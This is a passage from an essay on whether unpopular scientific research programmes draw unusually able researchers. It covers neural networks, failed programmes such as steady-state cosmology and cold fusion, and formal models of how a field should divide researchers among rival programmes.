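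However, a survey that misses people who have already quit could find a large gap even if both groups were equally committed at the start. Suppose 400 people joined in the 1970s, and 100 of them were determined to stay for good. By 1990, all 100 are still there, but only 30 of the other 300 are. A survey would find that 77 percent of the remaining pioneers were determined to stay. If the people who joined in the late 1980s had the same mix, a survey soon after they arrived would find only 25 percent. Comparing people of the same age does not solve this problem, because the pioneers had already had years in which the less committed could leave.

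By 1990, pioneers also had more to lose by leaving. They had spent years gaining skills, students and a reputation in a field that had suddenly become valuable, and this may have shaped their plans as much as temperament did. Following up with the same people in 2000 would have been a good test, because neural networks fell out of favour again in the 1990s.

Pioneers who were still in the field in 1990 were therefore unusually committed to it, but they may have been no more committed than other people when they joined. So a funder can treat a long record in an unpopular programme as good evidence that someone will persist, but a student's decision to join one last month may be very little evidence of that.

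### Changing direction after 2012

The boom that followed the 2012 ImageNet result lets us study people who had to decide what to do after neural networks had succeeded. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed more than 5,000 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, in the ten years before the boom. By 2013 these researchers had been publishing for over a decade on average, and deep learning, the modern name for work on neural networks with many layers, was about to displace the statistical methods that had dominated the conferences.

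For each researcher and year, Bao and colleagues scored how similar the text of her new conference papers was to that of her earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured impact by how highly her papers' citation counts ranked among papers from the same conference and year.

Before 2013, researchers who stuck to familiar subjects did about as well in citations as those who did not. After that, every ten extra points of similarity were associated with a fall of about 1.8 percentile points in the citation ranking. Every ten points were also associated with roughly a quarter of a paper more per year. The higher output may be one reason why most researchers moved only a moderate distance, even though average impact kept rising among those who moved further. The effect on citations was small compared with other influences, since the full model accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation.

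Researchers changed direction less after a productive year. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of similarity, whereas moving from the bottom to the top of the citation ranking was associated with only 1.5. Researchers in large or long-established teams also changed less. These results fit the idea that people with a lot invested in the mainstream are reluctant to leave it. But the model compares each researcher with herself in other years, so it is mainly evidence about when a researcher changes direction, not about whether stars are more conservative than their less successful colleagues.

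Bao and colleagues argue that the rise of deep learning gave lower-status researchers an opening by making established expertise less valuable. As evidence, they point out that researchers with high impact in one year tended to have lower impact in the next. This is weak support, because in any field someone who has just had an unusually good year will probably have a more ordinary one next.

More seriously, the similarity score does not distinguish neural-network veterans from everyone else, which makes it harder to tell who entered early. A researcher who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and continued would count as persistent, and so would a statistician who ignored them. The average penalty for persistence combines both groups, although the veterans presumably did very well. Teams that published just after 2012 had, on average, worked together more often before, and Bao and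 colleagues suggest that these were the groups already at the centre of deep learning.

Joining after 2012 was also a very different career decision from joining in 1975. In 2013, LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, and ICML and NeurIPS gradually shifted towards the same topics. A researcher who switched then could see that the method worked and could expect interest in it at leading conferences.

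Bao and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Hill and colleagues' *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), as evidence that researchers who change direction often find it harder to produce work and to get others to value it. A person who moved into an unpopular programme would probably face the same difficulties, and would have few colleagues there to cite the results. We can therefore learn little about the rewards for joining early from the rewards for switching after 2012.

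They may not even show what a typical researcher would have gained by switching after 2012. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that those who moved furthest may have had skills that happened to suit deep learning, in which case others who made the same move would have gained less.

### New topics and young researchers

Nature News (2015) reported on an analysis of more than 20 million biomedical papers from the previous 70 years. The analysis found that young researchers were much more likely than older ones to study innovative topics, and that senior researchers were more likely to publish on such topics when they were supervising someone younger.

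Learning Planet Institute's *Quantifying the rise and fall of research fields* reports a similar pattern, summarising a study of 1.5 million papers in 175 fields of physics, mathematics and computer science. To compare very different fields at the same stage, the research team described each one by when its output peaked and how long it stayed active. Fields typically had small, interdisciplinary teams of early-career researchers in their early stages and large, specialised teams in their late ones.

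But a new topic is not always unpopular. Nature News described the biomedical topics as "hot", and a young biologist who takes up a hot topic is following the fashion. Hinton's students in the early 2000s did nearly the opposite by taking up an old idea that most of their field had abandoned. The study of 175 fields also probably leaves out ideas that never attracted enough papers to count as a field, which would include many unpopular programmes that failed.

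Youth does not imply ability either. Baten (2025) gives reasons why beginners might be worse or better than experienced scientists at changing a field's direction. As a field advances, its existing knowledge takes longer to learn, so beginners may not know enough to improve on it. But they are also less attached to accepted ideas and more willing to take intellectual risks. An unpopular programme full of students could therefore be unusually original without having more than its share of able researchers.

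*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), by Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, is about how scientists choose between safe and risky problems. Bao and colleagues cite it and related work for the finding that established strategies bring scientists reliable but modest recognition, while departing from them is riskier. Most scientists depart from them only slightly. If rewards vary more in risky work, the selection model described earlier implies that it favours able people, but only if both kinds of work reward sufficiently similar talents.

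Researchers can also be unusually original without having stronger publication records than their peers. Tian (2025), in *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners*, compared 7,353 prize-winners with other scientists from the same fields and career stages. Until the year of the prize, the two groups had statistically indistinguishable records of publications and citations, yet the winners more often combined ideas in new ways. This difference is not surprising, because prize committees look for originality, but it suggests that a programme could attract unusually original people whose publication records looked ordinary. A funder who ranked applicants by those records would not notice their originality.

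### University rank and ability

One result from the 1990 survey bears more directly on talent. In a preliminary analysis, Rappa and Debackere found that students who had joined early were more likely to be at top-ranked universities than students who had joined late (*p* below 0.005). They used a ranking of the top 100 American research universities by the citation impact of their publications.

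The *p*-value shows that luck is an unlikely explanation, and we can also use it to estimate roughly how large the difference must have been. Suppose we pick one early student and one late student at random. If rank had nothing to do with when they joined, the early student would be at the higher-ranked university half the time. The sample contained about 66 early students and 152 late ones. With groups of that size or smaller, a *p*-value below 0.005 means that the early student would be at the higher-ranked university about 60 percent of the time or more.

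If university rank follows a bell curve in both groups, 60 percent corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. The gap in ability would be much smaller if rank is a poor guide to ability. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, it would be about 0.1 standard deviations, and researchers in the top 1 percent of ability would be about 1.3 times as common among the early students as among the late ones. The true difference could be larger, because 60 percent is a minimum, but the early students need not have been extraordinary to produce this result.

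The unusual group could be the students who joined during the boom rather than the early students. Among the late entrants, those who joined as students were less likely to have attended top-ranked universities than those who joined after finishing their degrees. Neural networks were spreading during the boom to universities that had never taught them before.

Well-resourced universities may also be quick to take up new fields in general. Jappe and Heinze (2016) studied how German and American universities responded to two celebrated breakthroughs, the scanning tunnelling microscope and buckminsterfullerene, a football-shaped carbon molecule. Universities with growing budgets and many professors were among the first to follow them up. Neither subject was unpopular after its breakthrough. If strong universities generally start early, early students in any field will tend to have good credentials,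 whether or not their colleagues approve of the subject.

The survey also does not include a comparison group of students who chose symbolic AI in the 1970s. Many of them were at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and would have ranked very highly by the same measure. Students at weaker universities may also have given up on neural networks sooner, for lack of money or contacts, and the survey would not include those who did so before 1988.

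University rank may also lose its value as a guide to ability as a career goes on. *Scientists at Major and Minor Universities* (Debackere and Rappa, 1995) examined the careers of 373 neural-network researchers who had graduated from American universities. Those from prestigious graduate schools tended to hold posts at more prestigious universities during their first five years after graduating, but the effect was no longer significant after that. Employers may have relied on the university's name until they had better evidence about the person.

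Debackere and Rappa also found that whether people entered before or after the field won acceptance apparently made no difference to the prestige of their later employers. If taken at face value, this implies that entering early did no lasting harm to their careers, and that able students had less to lose by joining than Smolin's account of string theory suggests. But the data probably leave out researchers who failed to find any academic job, and the boom of the late 1980s may have made up for earlier setbacks. A student in 1975 could not have known that they would find an academic job or that the boom would come.

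Some unpopular activities require money that only eminent people can raise. Stuart and Ding (2006) studied academic scientists who founded companies. When many colleagues still doubted that scientists should do this, the founders were among the most admired members of their profession, mainly because investors would back only prominent scientists at prestigious universities. Neural-network research in the 1970s was much cheaper to start, and a student with a willing supervisor and access to a computer could do it. When entry costs little, the credentials of early entrants should depend more on who wants to join and less on who can get funding.

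These data are compatible with either mild positive selection into neural networks or none. The survey's early students had better credentials than later students, but any new field might show the same pattern. A better test would be to compare the grades and admission scores of 1970s graduate students in neural networks with those of their peers in symbolic AI, if universities still have the records.

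## Unpopular programmes that failed and popular ones that drew talent

Neural networks, continental drift and Bayesian statistics all eventually won acceptance. Steady-state cosmology, the S-matrix approach to particle physics and cold fusion did not, although each had eminent supporters. We cannot use these three to estimate how often talented minorities fail, since they are well known partly because of their supporters. But we can use them to check whether the successful programmes had anything the failed ones lacked.

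### Steady-state cosmology

In 1948 Fred Hoyle, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed that the universe had no beginning and has always looked much as it does now. Astronomers knew that galaxies were moving apart, so the theory required new matter to keep the average density constant. If distances grow by a fraction *H* each year, volumes grow by a fraction of about 3*H*, so the new matter added each year must be about 3*H* times the existing density. *Quasi-Steady-State and Related Cosmological Models* (Kragh, 2012) gives the original estimate as three hydrogen atoms per cubic metre every million years, far too few to detect.

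Hoyle was one of the most able astrophysicists of the 20th century. In the 1950s he worked out with William Fowler and Geoffrey and Margaret Burbidge how stars make the heavier elements. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Fred Hoyle*, Fowler later won a Nobel Prize for this work, but Hoyle, who was more controversial, did not share it. Hoyle wrote that to achieve anything worthwhile in research, "it is necessary to go against the opinions of one's fellows".

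The steady-state theory was easy to test in principle. Light from distant regions left them long ago, so if the universe never changes, those regions should look like nearby ones. Critics expected to refute the theory quickly, but Kragh thinks it did remarkably well for most of the 1950s. Then radio astronomers at Cambridge counted distant radio sources, and their counts did not fit the theory. In 1965 two other radio astronomers discovered faint microwaves coming from every direction, which the rival big-bang theory explained easily and the steady-state theory did not.

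Hoyle carried on with a few others, mainly Jayant Narlikar and later Geoffrey Burbidge. They suggested that tiny iron needles in space turn starlight into microwaves, though nobody had direct astronomical evidence of such needles. In 1993 they published a revised theory in which the universe grows over the very long run while expanding and contracting in 40-billion-year cycles. Burbidge, Hoyle and Narlikar (1999) were still arguing against the big bang in *A Different Approach to Cosmology*.

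Few people outside the group cited the revised theory. Its supporters complained that observers thought to favour it had never received time on the Hubble Space Telescope, and Kragh accepts that social factors contributed to the neglect. But Narlikar himself admitted, in a review with the physicist T. Padmanabhan, that the theory needed to make clear predictions instead of explaining observations after the fact. The theory closely matches what Lakatos called a degenerating programme, and at least two outstanding scientists worked on it.

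### The S-matrix

In the early 1960s the S-matrix approach was fashionable. The S-matrix is a table of numbers, one for each way particles can enter and leave a collision, from which physicists can calculate how likely each outcome is. Geoffrey Chew, a theorist at Berkeley, wanted to find these numbers from general requirements, without describing what happens during the collision. The University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam* explains two of these requirements, that probabilities must add up to one and that causes must come before effects.

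Chew added the "bootstrap" principle, that particles such as protons and mesons produce the forces responsible for their own existence. For example, two pions can attract each other by exchanging a rho meson, and this attraction can bind them into a rho meson. Chew hoped only one set of particles would be consistent with all these requirements, so that physicists could calculate the particles' masses instead of measuring them.

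He had already done distinguished work. He had been a student of Enrico Fermi, and Berkeley Lab counts a 1956 theory of meson scattering he developed with Francis Low among his most important early achievements. His 1962 American Physical Society prize is weaker evidence of his ability, because the Nuclear Museum says it was for the bootstrap itself.

The programme had an early success when Chew and Steven Frautschi plotted particles' spins against their masses. The proton fell on the same curve as heavier particles, which suggested that it was no more fundamental than they were. But the calculations worked only for collisions involving two particles at a time. Chew said in an interview with Capra (1984), in *Bootstrap Physics*, that nobody had ever really got past this obstacle. Capra was an admirer who published the interview for Chew's sixtieth birthday, which makes the admission more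 credible.

Meanwhile Murray Gell-Mann, who had been enthusiastic about parts of Chew's programme, proposed that protons and mesons are made of quarks. By the mid-1970s most particle physicists had accepted a theory of quarks based on the kind of equations that Chew had told them to abandon. Chew stayed with his programme because he thought the difficulties were "just lack of imagination" and not a fault in the idea. The programme was still useful, because string theory grew out of a formula that Gabriele Veneziano found in 1968 while looking for an S-matrix with the right properties.

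### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Salt Lake City that they had produced nuclear fusion in a glass jar. They had passed a current through heavy water and measured more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society and a leader in his field. Julian Schwinger, who had won a Nobel Prize in Physics, later tried to explain the effect.

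ASME's *Cold Fusion 25 Years Later* says that Pons and Fleischmann had left out basic control measures. Several laboratories failed to reproduce their result, and others that had confirmed it changed their minds. Ten years after the announcement, Physics World reported that no experiment had convinced the sceptics and that most of the big funders had pulled out. Douglas Morrison, a persistent critic, saw "less science, fewer scientists, fewer funds", but more potential investors.

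Cold fusion became unpopular only after its main evidence had collapsed, so staying with it was a very different choice from taking up neural networks in 1975. Some who stayed may have hoped to get rich. Ability can also be narrow. Fleischmann was an expert in electrochemistry, but his claim was about nuclear physics.

### Quantum foundations

Quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of different measurement results. Einstein suspected that particles have further properties, now called hidden variables, that determine the results in advance. In the early 1960s most physicists thought that the theory's founders had dealt with this question, or that it belonged to philosophy because no experiment could answer it. *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (Freire, 2006) describes how a small group of dissenters brought the question into the laboratory.

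John Bell, who worked on particle theory and accelerators at CERN, near Geneva, found a way to test a large class of hidden-variable theories. A simplified version of his argument starts with a source that sends pairs of photons to two distant detectors. Each detector has two settings, and each result counts as +1 or −1. Suppose that the photons carry their results with them, and that the setting at one end cannot affect the result at the other. Every pair then has four fixed numbers, *A* and *A*′ for the settings on the left and *B* and *B*′ for those on the right. The quantity

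*A*(*B* − *B*′) + *A*′(*B* + *B*′)

always equals 2 or −2, because one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. Its average over many pairs therefore cannot be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

Bell published his theorem in 1965. John Clauser, who was finishing a doctorate at Columbia, and Abner Shimony, who taught physics and philosophy in Boston, separately saw how to test it with light and decided to collaborate. Freire found that only three papers, one of them by Bell, had cited the theorem before Clauser and Shimony's proposals appeared in 1969. In 1972 Clauser and Stuart Freedman measured a quantity that could not exceed 0.25 if Bell's assumptions held, and got 0.300, with an error of 0.008. Richard Holt and Francis Pipkin at Harvard got 0.216, which was below the limit, when quantum mechanics predicted 0.266. They suspected a mistake and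 never published the result.

Two more experiments in 1976 agreed with quantum mechanics. In 1982 Alain Aspect's group in France reported a value of 2.697, with an error of 0.015, for the quantity that cannot exceed 2 under local hidden-variable theories. Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics.

Clauser's career suffered for his part in this. Physics Today's *Physics Nobel honors foundational quantum entanglement experiments* (2022) says his professors had told him that he needed a mainstream topic to get a job. His former supervisor warned departments in letters of recommendation against hiring him to do such experiments, and one department chairman asked whether his work was real physics. He never got the academic post he wanted, though jobs in physics were scarce for everyone in the early 1970s. The career of Klaus Tausk, a young physicist who had criticised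 the orthodox view, faltered after his adviser refused to attend his thesis defence, according to Physics Today's *The Quantum Dissidents*.

Other researchers suffered much less. Holt remembered indifference at Harvard, not hostility. When David Wick, who wrote a book on the subject, asked several of the physicists whether the work had damaged their careers, each said no. Bell had a secure job and a reputation in another subject, and Shimony had a philosophy post to fall back on. When Aspect described his plan to Bell, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent position, which he did. In this case, job security seems to explain who could risk working on an unpopular subject at least as well as ability does.

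Clauser succeeded professionally, but his experiments helped to confirm the quantum mechanics he had hoped to overthrow. Freire's later study of nine physicists involved in the debate again found professional success alongside disappointed hopes. A funder would have turned Clauser down if the test was whether he was likely to be right about quantum mechanics, but might have funded him if the test was whether the experiment was worth doing.

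### String theory and the pull of a popular programme

String theory attracted exceptional people after it became popular. At first it had few researchers and little funding (*String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation*, 2009). By 1984 it could solve some key problems in unifying the forces of nature, and many people working on unification suddenly turned to it (Polchinski, *Guest Blogger*, 2006). *String and M-theory* (2011), a defence by the physicist Michael Duff, names four Nobel laureates who took up string theory: Murray Gell-Mann, Abdus Salam, Steven Weinberg and David Gross. All four did their prize-winning work before 1984, so string theory's later standing cannot have inflated this measure of their ability.

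Critics and defenders of string theory agree that it attracted talent but disagree about why. Smolin (2007), in *Response to review of The Trouble with Physics by Joe Polchinski*, asked how "our best and brightest" could have seized on a theory that decades later had no complete formulation and made no falsifiable predictions. He blamed groupthink, the belief that string theory was the "only game in town", and the advantages in sponsorship and jobs that a large programme offers. Polchinski (2007), in *Science or Sociology?*, replied that the concentration on string theory was overwhelmingly "a scientific judgement, made by a very diverse group of theorists".

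The timing favours Polchinski's explanation for the first wave. *String Theory and General Methodology* points out that physicists had moved into string theory from other work when it offered little funding and few jobs. Smolin's explanation is more plausible for students who arrived later, when string theorists held many of the important posts. Theorists also had few new experimental results to work on. Perl used the word "waiting" to sum up the mood at a major particle-physics conference in 1986.

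In *The String Wars*, Peter Woit, another prominent critic of string theory, says that he and Smolin argued for research into alternatives and never called for physicists to stop working on the theory.

Gell-Mann supported parts of the S-matrix programme while it was making progress, then quarks, then strings. One career is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that able people go where they expect progress, whether or not many others are working there.

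### What the failures do to the arithmetic

A list of famous successes can mislead. Suppose 40 of 200 unpopular programmes are rich in talent, and 10 percent of those succeed, compared with 2.5 percent of the others.

| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in talent | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Others | 4 | 156 | 160 |
| All | 8 | 192 | 200 |

Half of the eight successes are rich in talent. A historian who studied only those eight might conclude that half of all unpopular programmes are, but the true figure is one in five. If one in five popular programmes is also rich in talent, unpopularity does not attract unusually able researchers, but the history of successful unpopular programmes would look the same as if it did.

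Selective memory could make the error larger. If people remember all four successes by talented groups but only one of the other successes, 80 percent of the successes they remember will be by talented groups. They will also tend to forget the 36 talented groups that failed, nine times as many as succeeded.

Talent is still a useful sign in this example. A talent-rich programme has a 10 percent chance of success, compared with 4 percent for a programme chosen at random. A funder who backed only the 40 talent-rich programmes would pay for a fifth of all programmes and expect half of the successes. But this advantage depends on the assumption that talent makes success four times as likely, and nobody has measured the real figure. If talent made no difference, the same funder would expect only a fifth of the successes.

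### Signs of success while the outcome was open

Funders must decide before the outcome is known, so they need early signs. An obvious one is whether a programme produces new results that others can test. Bell's theorem did, but so did the steady-state theory and cold fusion, both of which failed their tests. The S-matrix programme's curves were a success, and a funder in 1962 could reasonably have expected more to follow. Testable results may therefore be more useful for finding out quickly whether a programme is wrong than for predicting that it will succeed.

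A better sign might be that a programme needs a tool that is about to become cheap or much faster. The first experiments on Bell's theorem took about 200 hours to collect their data. In 1976 Edward Fry and Randall Thompson collected theirs in 80 minutes, using a new kind of laser that they could tune to the exact wavelength they needed. Neural networks and Bayesian statistics also had to wait for better computers. Chew's main obstacle was that nobody knew how to do the calculation, and a cheaper or faster tool was unlikely to change that.

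Even so, it can be hard to predict which tool will matter. Two physicists invented this type of laser in 1965, but people took several years to see that tuning was its most important feature. Better instruments can also end a programme, as radio telescopes did with the steady-state theory.

Recruits from other fields may bring skills that a programme lacks. Many who tested Bell's theorem had trained in optics, and Hopfield brought physicists into neural networks. But outsiders also founded cold fusion. Whether newcomers can solve the problem holding the programme back probably matters more than whether they come from another field.

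Patterns of collaboration might be a more objective sign. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, studied networks in which two scientists are linked if they have written a paper together. As a field forms, small separate groups join until most of its authors belong to one connected network. Bettencourt and Kaiser found that this transition had similar mathematical features in different fields.

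The number of newcomers may be a poorer guide. *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (2010) examined two physics topics that had peaked in the 1990s. New authors kept joining, but the largest connected group had shrunk to less than 1 percent of all authors. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018), however, argues that a few example fields cannot establish a universal pattern, and proposes using software to identify many more. A connected network also doesn't show that a theory is true, since cosmologists could write papers together just as easily if the theory they believed in were false.

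All of these signs rest on a handful of cases chosen by people who knew how each one ended, and it is easy to find a pattern in so few. Suppose someone compares quantum foundations with the three failures on ten unrelated yes-or-no traits, each with an even chance of being present in any programme. Even if none of the traits is related to success, there is about a 48 percent chance that at least one will be present in quantum foundations and absent from all three failures.

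## Mathematical models of dividing researchers among programmes

Early signs of success are unreliable, so a field takes a large risk if it puts all its researchers on the most promising programme. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed why a field should often divide its researchers among programmes, even when everyone agrees which is most promising.

He began with an imaginary episode set in the 1780s, when some chemists still believed that burning objects give off a substance called phlogiston and others followed Antoine Lavoisier's new theory. He supposed that the phlogiston theory had a 51 percent chance of being true until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier cut it to 49 percent. If every chemist had worked on the more likely theory, the whole profession would have switched at noon. Each chemist would have behaved reasonably,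 but nobody would ever have been working on the other theory, even though it was almost as likely to be true.

### The best division of 100 researchers

Kitcher's main example concerned two ways of finding the structure of a molecule: taking X-ray photographs, or guessing and building models. X-rays have the better chance of success, but if every chemist chooses them and only model-building would have worked, the field never finds the structure.

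The figures below apply his formula to an invented field of 100 researchers. They can join a leading programme or a minority programme, and at most one of these can succeed. If the leading programme has *n* members and the minority programme has *m*, their chances of success are

leading: 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/20))

minority: 0.3(1 − e^(−*m*/20))

The leading programme's chance of success never exceeds 60 percent, however many people join, because its basic idea may be wrong. The number 20 determines how quickly the benefit of adding people shrinks. A programme reaches 63 percent of its maximum chance with 20 members and 95 percent with 60.

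Since the programmes cannot both succeed, the field's total chance is the sum of the two. At the best division, one more researcher would add the same amount to either programme, because otherwise the field could gain by moving someone. An extra member adds about 0.03e^(−*n*/20) to the leading programme's chance and 0.015e^(−*m*/20) to the minority programme's. Setting these equal gives

e^((*n* − *m*)/20) = 2, so *n* − *m* = 20 ln 2 ≈ 14.

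The best division is therefore about 57 to 43, which gives the field an 83 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if everyone joins the leading programme. The leading programme is twice as promising but should get only 14 more people, because after the first few dozen members each newcomer adds very little. The division doesn't need to be exact. Even a split of 90 to 10 would raise the chance from 60 to 71 percent, about half of the possible gain.

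No central planner assigns scientists to programmes, so Kitcher asked what ambitious researchers would do if left to themselves. Suppose they care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and every member of the successful programme is equally likely to win it. A researcher's chance of the prize is then her programme's chance of success divided by its number of members. Researchers will move to the programme that gives them the better chance until the two are about equal, which happens at a split of about 72 to 28. The field's chance of making the discovery is then 81 percent, close to the best possible. Researchers who only wanted to be in the programme most likely to succeed would all have joined the leading one. Kitcher concluded that the desire for fame can help science by spreading researchers across programmes.

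### What talent changes

If the minority programme has attracted unusually able people, each of whom does the work of two, its chance of success becomes 0.3(1 − e^(−*m*/10)), and an extra member adds about 0.03e^(−*m*/10). This equals the leading programme's 0.03e^(−*n*/20) when *n* is twice *m*, so the best division is now 67 to 33. The greater ability of the minority programme's members is a reason to give it fewer people, because 33 of them can do the work of 66.

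In a field of only 20 researchers, talent has the opposite effect and increases the number of people the minority programme should have. With ordinary members, the leading programme should still have 14 more people than the minority one, so the best division is about 17 to 3. If the minority programme's members count double, the best division is about 13 to 7.

| Field | Minority programme's members | Best division | Chance of success |
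|---|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers | Ordinary | 57 to 43 | 83% |
| 100 researchers | Count double | 67 to 33 | 87% |
| 20 researchers | Ordinary | 17 to 3 | 39% |
| 20 researchers | Count double | 13 to 7 | 44% |

The effect reverses when *m* is about 14, the size at which an ordinary programme reaches half of its maximum chance. Below that size, 0.03e^(−*m*/10) is greater than 0.015e^(−*m*/20), so an extra member adds more to a programme where everyone counts double than to an ordinary programme of the same size. Ability is therefore a reason to add people to a programme only while it is far from saturated. In a larger programme, able members have already done most of what more people could achieve.

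The calculation also assumes that the next recruit will be as able as the existing members. If ten members each count as two ordinary researchers and the eleventh is ordinary, she adds about 40 percent less than she would to a group of ten ordinary researchers. So a funder who admires a programme's current members still has to find out who would join next.

Finally, the members count double only in the minority programme. This could be true if they have talents that the mainstream cannot use, as in refugee sorting, or if the programme trains people unusually well. But if they would do twice as much work anywhere, moving one of them to the minority programme takes two people's work away from the leading programme. Then only the total effort in each programme matters, and the model gives no reason to prefer having the ablest people in either. *Diversity, rationality, and the division of cognitive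 labor* treats specialised skills more fully, by modelling scientists who have fixed skills and look for problems to solve, instead of starting with a problem and choosing an approach.

### Critical mass

In the models so far, the first few members of a programme are the most useful. Kitcher also considered programmes that make little progress until they reach a certain size. In this version, a programme's chance of success is its maximum chance multiplied by 3*x*² − 2*x*³, where *x* is its number of members divided by the number it needs to reach that maximum.

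Suppose that number is 30. Any division that gives each programme at least 30 of the 100 researchers is then equally good. Researchers competing for a prize would stay at a division of 67 to 33 once they reached it, but they might never reach it. If all 100 start in the leading programme, each has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize, and anyone who moves to the other programme alone reduces her chance to 0.1 percent. Moving improves their chances only if at least eight people go together, after which others gain by following them.

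Kitcher suggested that heads of laboratories could solve this problem, because their students move with them. A researcher who could do the work of eight would also gain by leaving, even if nobody followed. This version of the model therefore gives exceptional researchers and heads of large groups a reason to found unpopular programmes, but it gives able students no special reason to join later. Someone who would do twice the work in either programme has about twice the chance of the prize in either, so her ability doesn't affect her choice.

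### Which numbers matter

These results depend little on exactly how promising each programme is. If a funder believes the minority programme's maximum chance is 10 percent when it is actually 30, the funder will divide researchers 68 to 32, and the field's chance will be 82 percent instead of 83.

The speed of saturation matters far more. If a programme needed 200 members to reach 63 percent of its maximum chance, instead of 20, all 100 researchers should join the leading programme. With 20, even a programme with a maximum chance of 1 percent should get nine researchers, because adding them to the 91 in the leading programme would barely raise that programme's chance of success. A funder should therefore find out how many people each programme can usefully employ before debating its exact prospects. Kitcher chose his curves to illustrate the problem and did not estimate them from the history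 of any real field.

The assumption that only one programme can succeed also exaggerates the benefit of dividing researchers. If each programme's success were independent of the other's, the best division would be 63 to 37. The chance of at least one success would then be 68 percent, 8 percentage points more than if everyone joined the leading programme. That gain is about a third as large as the gain when only one programme can succeed.

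Kitcher used a different calculation for rival theories, because a field that works only on a false theory may end up believing it. Suppose two theories have chances *q*₁ and *q*₂ of being true, which add up to 1, and everyone works on the likelier one. The field gains *u*₁ if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false, so the expected gain is (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁. If the field divides its effort, it gains a smaller amount *u*₂, provided that the true theory overcomes its current problems, which has probability *p*. Dividing is better when

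*p* *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁.

If *u*₂ is 70 percent of *u*₁, the field should divide when the theories' chances are 60 and 40 percent, as long as *p* is above about 0.29, but it should never divide when the chances are 90 and 10 percent. The case for supporting a minority is therefore strong when the theories' chances are close. When the minority's theory has a much lower chance, the case depends on which of Kitcher's calculations fits the situation.

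All these calculations assume that researchers can change programmes without difficulty. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* examines the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another, and stresses well-planned training and recruitment. Students are presumably the easiest to redirect, since they have the least to unlearn.

### Rewarding only the first discovery

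The priority rule is the custom of crediting only the first person to make a discovery. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that the rule benefits society by leading researchers to divide themselves efficiently among programmes, even though it seems to waste the work of everyone who comes second.

Michael Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards scientists for how much they add to their own programme's chance of success. In his model, more researchers join the programme with the greater potential under the priority rule than under Marge, which brings the field closer to the best division.

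The field of 100 researchers shows how this could happen. If the two programmes' successes are independent, the best division is 63 to 37. Marge produces 57 to 43, which puts too many people in the minority programme, because it rewards them even for repeating the leading programme's discovery. If the field instead rewards these contributions only when the programme succeeds first, and each programme is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the division is 59 to 41. This is closer to the best division, but all three give the field about a 68 percent chance of success, so the choice of reward scheme hardly matters in this example.

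The result also depends on researchers knowing what everyone else is doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists who chose between two equally valuable projects, one of which was harder and needed more people. The scientists were placed at random on a surface, and each could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance. When everyone could see everyone else, the scientists divided themselves well. When they could see only about half that far, most chose the easier project, and below about 30 percent, nobody chose the harder one. Each scientist saw only a few people on the easier project and so overestimated how much she could add to it.

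Muldoon and Weisberg also let the scientists in their model disagree about how hard the projects were. They argued that such disagreement is normal, because a programme's basic idea is either right or wrong, and its "chance of success" is an estimate on which people will differ. In a field of 500, disagreement led between 1 and 12 percent of scientists to choose the wrong project, usually the easier one. In a field of 50, about 17 percent chose wrongly, and the error favoured the harder project. The priority rule would worsen the usual bias towards the easier or likelier project, and might leave nobody on the less likely one. Ambition can therefore spread researchers out, as Kitcher hoped, but only if they know roughly how crowded each programme is.

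Even a researcher who comes first may not get the credit. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that individual scientists award prestige, rather than a central authority. They credit whoever they believe came first, and they often learn about a discovery from its best-known author. For example, social scientists named a famous model of residential segregation after Thomas Schelling, although James Sakoda had developed a more general version in a dissertation about twenty years earlier and published it in the same journal one issue before Schelling. In Rubin and Schneider's model, poorly connected groups can lose credit in this way even if nobody is biased against them, and the priority rule can then lead researchers away from the best division among programmes. Members of an unpopular programme are often poorly connected to the rest of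 their field, so they may expect less credit than Strevens's model assumes.

The rule may also encourage bad work. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that Strevens's defence assumes that findings will replicate, although the rule discourages scientists from checking. *How evolution can change science for the better* (ASU News, 2021) describes a simulation that addresses the related worry that scientists racing to be first will cut corners. A programme could therefore attract people by seeming to succeed, as cold fusion briefly did, before anyone had properly tested its results.

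### Stubbornness and temporary diversity

In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled how a field might abandon a good idea too soon, using stomach ulcers as his example. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in their stomachs. Most researchers then gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers and studied stomach acid instead. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Robin Warren saw them in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that these bacteria are the main cause of ulcers.

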